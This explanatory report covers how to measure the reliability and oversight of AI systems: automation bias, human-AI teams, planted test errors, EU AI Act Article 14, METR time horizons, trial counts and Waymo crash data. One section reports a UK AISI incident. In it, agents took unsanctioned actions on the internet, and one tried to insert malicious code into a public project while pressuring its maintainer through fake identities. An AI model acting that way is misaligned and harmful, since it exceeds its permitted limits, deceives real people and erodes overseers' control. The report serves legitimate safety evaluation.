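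The experiment probably overstates the harm in some respects. It compares readings under wrong advice with readings under right advice, rather than with unaided readings, so part of the gap may be there because good suggestions helped. The score also counts a reading in a neighbouring category as wrong, even if the patient would have received the same care. But the experiment may also understate the harm, because 12 errors in 40 is a very high rate. Radiologists who used a system that was wrong once in 1,000 scans would have better reasons to trust it, and might catch an even smaller share of its errors.

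A later simulation with trainee doctors, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, uses scores that more closely reflect harm. It groups the categories by what a doctor would do next, counting 1 and 2 as benign, 3 as intermediate, and 4 and 5 as malignant. It also scores the recommended treatment separately, and counts an answer as automation bias only if it matches the AI's wrong suggestion. A match doesn't prove that the suggestion caused the mistake, because some trainees might have made the same one without the AI.

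*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, summarises similar results from other fields. In chest radiography, clinicians followed incorrect AI advice even after being told that the system was unreliable. In pathology, an AI assistant improved overall performance but led readers to accept wrong suggestions on hard cases. If the chest radiography result holds up, warning reviewers about a system's faults will not be enough to stop them from following its incorrect advice.

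Language models may make the problem worse, because fluent, confident text can make an answer seem better founded than it is. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

### Human–AI combinations against two baselines

Whether people and AI systems do better together depends heavily on the baseline. Vaccaro and colleagues used two baselines in their 2024 meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences with Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size.

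On average, the combinations of humans and AI did better than humans alone, with a *g* of +0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). But they did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, with a *g* of −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07).

Two tasks from one set of experiments show how this happens. The last two columns convert the accuracies into skill scores.

| Task | AI alone | Human alone | Together | Skill against human | Skill against AI |
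|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% | 31% | −15% |
| Classifying bird photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% | 47% | 63% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Their overall results fit this, since humans and AI together outperformed the better of the two alone when that was the human (*g* of +0.46) and did worse when it was the AI (−0.54). In more than 95% of the systems, the human made the final decision. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference.

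Choosing the better of the human group and the AI system after the experiment sets a slightly unfair standard, since luck may have helped it come out ahead. If the two were equally good, and each score had a standard error of 0.14 standard deviations, the higher score would exceed the true level by about 0.08 on average. This bias matters only when the two are close, so it can explain at most a modest part of the −0.23.

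AI systems have improved a great deal since 2023, but a follow-up by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found much the same pattern. It covered only generative AI and collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. Human-AI combinations did better than humans alone by 0.53 but worse than the better partner alone by 0.35. Combinations did better on both comparisons when the human and the AI had different parts of the task. This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over humans alone, though Vaccaro et al. warn that such comparisons between studies do not establish causes.

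The −0.35 estimate comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experiments didn't test the AI alone. AI agents also did the searching, screening and data extraction, and the authors checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check. The finding is more credible because it agrees with the 2024 analysis, which was done by hand, but the size of the effect is less certain than the confidence interval of −0.52 to −0.18 implies.

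Neither analysis can show whether people catch rare, severe errors. Many of the experiments in the 2024 analysis measured only overall accuracy, and some used as few as 15 images, too few to include an error that occurs once in 1,000 cases. A reviewer can also reduce harm while lowering overall accuracy, so an experiment that scored only accuracy would count that reviewer as a loss. Reviewer B, with 990 wrong overrides, would raise the number of wrong outputs from 1,010 to 1,693 but prevent a net 6,310 units of harm, before the cost of review.

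### Planted test cases

Airports use threat image projection to measure how often screeners catch threats they almost never see. The system inserts a pre-recorded X-ray image of a weapon or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. If the screener reports it, the system immediately reveals that it was a test. Many countries require the system, and airports also use it to identify weak screeners (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training, as Becker and colleagues describe.

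A hospital could do the same with AI output by inserting known errors, such as a wrong dose in a draft note. It would remove any that the reviewer missed before they could affect a patient. This solves two of the problems with real errors, because the hospital knows the right answer and can produce as many cases as it needs. If a reviewer checks 1,000 notes a month and one of them contains a severe error, the reviewer sees about 12 real severe errors a year. Planting an error in one note in 100 would add 120 cases a year.

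Planted errors also help to estimate how many real ones a checker missed. If B catches 70% of the planted severe errors and 7 real ones over the same period, there were probably about 10 real ones, so B missed about 3. But this works only if planted and real errors are equally hard to spot. If B catches just 35% of the real ones, there were about 20, and B missed about 13.

Planted cases can be too easy to spot. Riz à Porta and colleagues explain that projected threats sometimes look unrealistic because of visual artefacts or implausible scenarios. If a fifth of the planted errors are obvious fakes that everyone catches, a reviewer who catches half of the rest will appear to catch 60% of errors.

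Planting errors also changes how people search. In the first experiment by Becker and colleagues, 102 students looked for a letter T among L shapes, with a T present in 10% of 250 ordinary trials. For about half the students, one block of trials also contained 50 planted targets, each followed by feedback. This raised the share of trials with a target to 25%, and these students then found more of the unplanted targets. In a later experiment with 32 people and two kinds of target, planting raised the detection rate for unplanted targets from 68.0% to 75.6%.

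This is good for safety, but the measured catch rate applies only while the planting continues. A hospital that tested its reviewers for a month and then stopped could expect them to miss more errors afterwards. According to the last experiment, the benefit came from making targets seem more common, and feedback alone did not account for it. A hospital that planted errors in only 1% of notes might therefore see a much smaller effect.

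The benefit also did not extend to kinds of target that were never planted. In the second experiment, 160 people searched for either a T or an O. When all the planted targets were the same letter, people became better at finding that letter in the ordinary trials, but not the other. Eye tracking in the third experiment showed that planting drew people's eyes first to shapes that resembled the letter they had seen planted most often, which may explain this result. Planting did not make them inspect more items.

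The most serious limitation for a hospital is probably that it can plant only the kinds of error it has thought of. Reviewers who keep meeting planted dosage errors may become very good at checking doses but no better at noticing a missing allergy. Their score on the planted cases would then rise while their catch rate for unfamiliar errors stayed the same. Varying the planted errors and adding new types as real incidents reveal them would help, but couldn't cover a failure that nobody has seen yet.

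The hospital would also have to track wrong overrides, because a reviewer who expects planted errors might start to change notes that were fine. Becker and colleagues saw no increase in false alarms, but *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that an earlier study, which used bursts of common targets with feedback, found one. Every planted case contains an error, so the hospital would have to count wrong overrides on ordinary notes.

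### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include some used in medicine, hiring and credit scoring. Under the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, people must be able to oversee these systems effectively while they are in use. This oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, its autonomy and how people use it.

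Providers must supply the system in a way that enables the people who oversee it to:

- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely.

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as policing and border control. The second check helps most when the two people make different mistakes. If each wrongly confirms 10% of false matches, both would confirm only 1% if their errors were independent, but could confirm nearly 10% if the same resemblances misled them both.

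The article does not yet apply. The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act in 2026, set the start date at 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III and at 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws. Medical devices belong to the later group, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. According to the Omnibus, the delay is partly due to missing standards and guidance. The Omnibus also allows the Commission to limit requirements such as Article 14 for products whose own safety laws give equivalent protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify these limits, so the details for medical devices could still change.

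Article 14 sets no measure of effectiveness, such as a required catch rate or a limit on wrong overrides. Under the article, reviewers should remain aware of automation bias, but the chest radiography result suggests that people can know a system is unreliable and still follow it.

A measure could come from technical standards instead. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that harmonised standards will help providers to demonstrate compliance, and that one on human oversight is under development. DIN, the German standards body, published a draft called *AI trustworthiness framework* in August 2026. Its contents list has separate clauses on awareness of automation bias and on testing for it. The draft was open for public comment until 7 October, so the final version may differ.

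Langer and colleagues expect compliance checks to fall somewhere between checklists and experiments. A checklist might cover whether the reviewer has had training, knows about over-reliance and has a stop button. An experiment would measure whether reviewers detect the system's errors and override them correctly while monitoring it for a set period. Langer and colleagues warn that experiments need specialist skills and may have to be repeated after software updates or staff changes, but they add that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant.

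Reviewers A and B could both satisfy every item on such a checklist. Telling them apart would require an experiment that scored severe errors separately, but it might not need to be large. If one reviewer caught 20% of severe errors and the other caught 70%, planting about 20 such errors for each reviewer would give roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

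## Deciding whether an AI system is safe enough when severe failures are rare

A hospital that has measured its reviewers' catch rates must still decide whether the AI system makes few enough severe errors to be worth using. The usual evidence is a benchmark score, which is the average share of test tasks the system completes. A score of 90% doesn't show whether the system fails on the same tasks every time, or whether its failures are minor, such as misspelled names, or severe, such as deleted databases.

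### Task length and success rate

The required success rate makes a large difference in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, times human experts on software tasks. It then fits a curve to each AI model's results to predict the model's chance of success from the time the experts needed. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in expert time, at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. The 80% horizon is defined the same way.

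On METR's original tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. In January, METR (2026) published new estimates from a larger set of tasks, which raised the 50% horizon by 11%. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which followed in February, was about 12 hours. But Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set.

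Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate doesn't show whether a system is reliable, and that nobody has data at 95% or 99%. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, since the 50% and 80% horizons have done so. Even if METR is right, those horizons could be very short. The curve assumes that the log odds of success fall linearly with the log of task length. For Opus 4.5, raising the success rate from 50% to 80% (odds of 4 to 1) shortened the horizon by a factor of 10.7. Raising it from 50% to 99% (odds of 99 to 1) would shorten the horizon by a factor of 10.7^(ln 99 / ln 4), or about 2,600, to 7 seconds.

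The 7-second figure is an extrapolation, and probably a poor one. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming a straight line. Tasks that took humans 2 minutes were almost as hard for the models as tasks that took 30 minutes. A small change in ability can therefore greatly change an 80% horizon in that range. METR gives no 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

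Success on benchmark tasks may also differ from success at work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some kinds of code. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of real tasks OpenAI's agents can complete with 80% success has grown far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's results predict.

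Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). They added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and the models did worse on tasks that required judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). For example, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

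A time horizon also doesn't measure how much harm a failure does, so a failed attempt that wastes an hour counts the same as one that would have destroyed a customer's data. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's caveat that very few of its original tasks were "punishing".

### Succeeding once or every time

If an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, has a chance *p* of completing a task on each independent try, its chance of succeeding at least once in *k* tries, called pass@k, is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Its chance of succeeding every time, called pass^k, is *p*^*k*. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time will almost certainly succeed at least once in five tries, but it will succeed in all five only 59% of the time. Pass@k suits a programmer who can test five attempts and keep the one that works, while a company whose agent issues refunds that nobody checks needs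 pass^k.

Two agents with the same average can differ greatly on both. METR reported that on tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to 3 hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The table compares an agent like this, assuming it has a 50% chance of success on the mixed tasks, with one that has a 50% chance on every task.

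| | Average | At least one success in five | Five successes in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance on every task | 50% | 97% | 3% |
| Similar to GPT-5 | 50% | 66% | 34% |

The second agent is easier to use safely, because its users can learn which tasks to give it.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of consistency separately from accuracy. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks, and ran each task five times. They also reworded the instructions and made some of the agents' tools fail. For a task with success rate *p*, their consistency score is (2*p* − 1)², which is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. But with only five runs, an agent that succeeded at random half the time would score 0.2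 on average rather than 0.

Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose substantially but overall reliability improved only a little. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models still performed well when tools failed, but many did worse when the same instruction was reworded. Recent models' stated confidence matched their success rates better than before, but on the general assistant tasks it had not become noticeably better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

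For severity, another AI model looked for violations in the customer-service conversations, such as an incorrect refund or a skipped identity check. Low, medium and high severity counted as 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and

safety score = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

The newest models had far fewer violations, and severe ones were rare. Rabanser and colleagues keep this score out of their overall reliability average and treat any decline in it as a breach of a hard constraint. If the score were averaged in, an agent's good results elsewhere could hide the fact that it causes a catastrophe 1% of the time.

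The same thing can happen within the safety score. An agent with a high-severity violation in 1% of tasks and an agent with a low-severity violation in 4% both score 0.99. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most agent failures are benign but some are catastrophic, so a scale that weights the worst failure at only four times a minor one is probably too narrow.

### How many clean trials a safety claim needs

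An agent that committed no severe violation in five runs of all 26 customer-service tasks would have 130 clean runs. If the failure rate is *p* and runs are independent, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, which is about ln 20 / *n*, or roughly 3/*n*. For 130 runs, that is 2.3%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs, or about 47,000 runs in total if one of them fails.

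Even a system that meets the standard will often fail such a test. A system with a true failure rate of 1 in 20,000, half the permitted rate, would have only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. To have an 80% chance, its true rate would have to be about 1 in 134,000.

The 30,000 trials must also be independent. Running 300 tasks 100 times each produces 30,000 results, but if the agent always fails on certain tasks and never on others, those results count as only 300 trials and the bound is 1%. The trials should resemble real use, and the testers have to notice failures when they happen. Testers who would detect only half of the failures need 60,000 trials with no detected failures. They may have to start again after a major software update.

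Human review can reduce the number of trials needed. If reviewers catch 70% of severe errors, the system can make a severe error in 1 in 3,000 cases, and severe errors will get through in only 1 in 10,000. Showing that the system's own error rate is no higher than 1 in 3,000 takes about 9,000 trials without a severe error. But this works only if reviewers still catch 70% when errors are as rare as they are in practice.

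Some safety targets are too strict to verify by testing alone. Rabanser and colleagues cite US aviation's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Showing that an aircraft meets it would take three billion flight hours without such an error, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft. Aviation engineers therefore also model how systems can fail. This modelling is harder for a language model, because engineers cannot work out its behaviour from the known failure rates of its parts.

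### Ten incidents in 122 runs

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven AI models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet in 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

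Ten in 122 is 8.2%. The Wilson interval, a standard 95% interval for proportions, runs from 4.5% to 14%. But the average combines very different models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11–35% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5–15% |
| Five others | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8% |

These intervals are probably all too narrow because they assume the runs were independent. One agent left accounts and instructions on the code-sharing site GitHub, and later agents found and used them. AISI says most of the 19 unsanctioned actions came from a single sustained line of activity by Mythos 5.

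The 8.2% also does not estimate how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. It had not told the agents to use the live internet only for downloading tools. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable by permitted means. These conditions probably raised the rate by an unknown amount, and AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is elsewhere.

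Permissive conditions make sense for finding out what a model might do. If the behaviour had occurred in only 1 run in 10,000, the chance of seeing it in 122 runs would have been about 1%. If AISI fixed the setup and then saw 122 runs without the behaviour, the upper bound on its rate would still be 2.5%, which is far too high for software that performs millions of tasks.

### Automated driving

Robotaxis have a much longer record under real conditions. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its number of crashes, whoever was at fault, with the number expected from average human drivers driving the same distance in the same areas.

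The counts below follow from Waymo's published reductions. The intervals treat the human benchmark as exact, which makes little difference because the benchmark is based on billions of miles.

| Outcome of crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

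The most severe class has the widest interval because it rests on three crashes. Smaller samples can be misleading. Waymo's figures show 100% fewer serious crashes in Atlanta, but its cars had driven only 8.6 million miles there. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 serious crashes over that distance, so a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had a 15% chance of having none.

Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately, because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison. Suppose human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles. Over the distance Waymo has driven, they would have an average of 2.7 fatal crashes, and a fleet that was no safer would have a 7% chance of having none. A fleet with half the human rate would need to drive about 2 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing an improvement. Deaths are counted in the serious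 class, so a fleet with many deaths could not look safe just because it had few serious injuries.

As with hurricane forecasts, the result also depends on the baseline. Police never hear about many minor crashes by human drivers, whereas robotaxi companies must report even slight contact. To allow for this, Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported. Without the adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles instead of 3.8, and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. The serious-injury benchmark has no such adjustment, which if anything makes human drivers look safer.

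Another objection is that average drivers include drunk and distracted ones. A sober, attentive driver would be a harder standard, but Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. The age of the car seems to matter less. A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, led by the reinsurer Swiss Re with Waymo, found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than human drivers in the newest cars.

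The benchmark for serious crashes would have to be about 6.6 times too high for the interval to include no improvement. That is a large margin, but it applies only to the conditions in which the cars have driven. According to analysts cited by Quartz (2026), the cars use only urban roads that the company has already mapped. The comparison also excludes motorways, and Waymo pools results from many software versions. None of the five areas gets much snow, so a city with icy roads would need separate evidence.

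The reduction also depends on how the rarest crashes are classified. To identify serious crashes, Waymo requests police reports on those that its first report to the regulator listed as serious or fatal, and it marks a case as unknown if the police report has not arrived. If three of the unknown cases turned out to be serious, Waymo's total of serious crashes would double and the reduction would fall from 95% to 90%.

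Waymo acknowledges that this comparison does not establish that its cars are "safe enough". It decides whether they are before releasing a software version, using a safety case, which is a structured argument that the remaining risk is not unreasonable.

### Three decision rules

After comparing errors by severity, the office still has to decide whether a system is safe enough. Suppose three AI systems have each handled a million cases, and the office knows how many errors its current practice results in per million cases. A minor error does 1 unit of harm, a serious one 100 and a catastrophic one 10,000.

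| | Minor | Serious | Catastrophic | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current practice | 20,000 | 200 | 2 | 60,000 |
| System A | 5,000 | 50 | 3 | 40,000 |
| System B | 19,000 | 180 | 1 | 47,000 |
| System C | 30,000 | 400 | 0 | 70,000 |

As with the weather models on record heat, the choice of system depends on the scoring rule. An office that wants to minimise average harm would choose A. One that allows no class of error to become more common than it is now would choose B. One that rejects any system with a catastrophic failure could choose only C, which does more harm than current practice.

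The argument for the harm-weighted average is that it counts everyone who is hurt. Rejecting A in favour of current practice would avoid one catastrophe but cause an extra 150 serious errors and 15,000 minor ones. Waymo cites a similar argument against waiting for perfect automated cars. In a model by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, introducing slightly safer cars early prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

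But the average depends heavily on a disputed weight and on events that have rarely happened. A does less harm than current practice only if a catastrophe is weighted at less than 30,000 units, and less harm than B only if the weight is less than 13,500. The average also leaves out any catastrophe that has not yet happened, even though it may be the largest risk. After 100,000 cases without a catastrophe, the true rate could still be 3 in 100,000. At 10,000 units per catastrophe, that rate would mean 0.3 units of harm per case, eight times as much as B's minor and serious errors combined.

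With separate limits, a system can't make up for extra catastrophes by making fewer typing errors, and people can agree on the limits without agreeing how many minor errors equal one death. Rabanser and colleagues similarly suggest minimum levels of consistency and safety that an agent must reach before a company moves it from a trial into real use. The main objection is that a strict limit can exclude a system that would prevent a great deal of harm, such as A.

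A limit on the rarest class is also very hard to test. B had one catastrophe in a million cases, so its upper bound is 4.7 per million, well above the limit of 2. It passes only if the office compares the raw counts. Waymo would meet a limit set at the human rate in all three classes in the table, but the office couldn't tell whether it met a limit on fatal crashes. The company could offer only indirect evidence, such as its own study of reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. In simulation, its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

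A veto makes most sense when the harm is irreversible or has no clear upper limit, so that no number of small benefits could make up for it. A single failure may also reveal a fault that every copy of the system shares. When AISI's staff found the malicious code, they stopped all related evaluations within an hour, without first estimating a failure rate.

However, using a veto to approve systems gives developers a reason to test less. A system that fails catastrophically once in 10,000 cases has a 90% chance of passing 1,000 trials but only a 5% chance of passing 30,000. Fixing the number of trials in advance would remove that incentive, but luck would still matter. If A and C had the same true rate of catastrophes, A would have all three catastrophes one time in eight.

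With enough use, a veto on any system that fails catastrophically would exclude almost every system, including those much safer than people. If a serious crash counted as a catastrophe, Waymo's three serious crashes would have taken its cars off the road, although human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. A catastrophic failure is a good reason to stop and investigate, but the decision to resume should depend on what the investigation finds and how much harm the alternative does.
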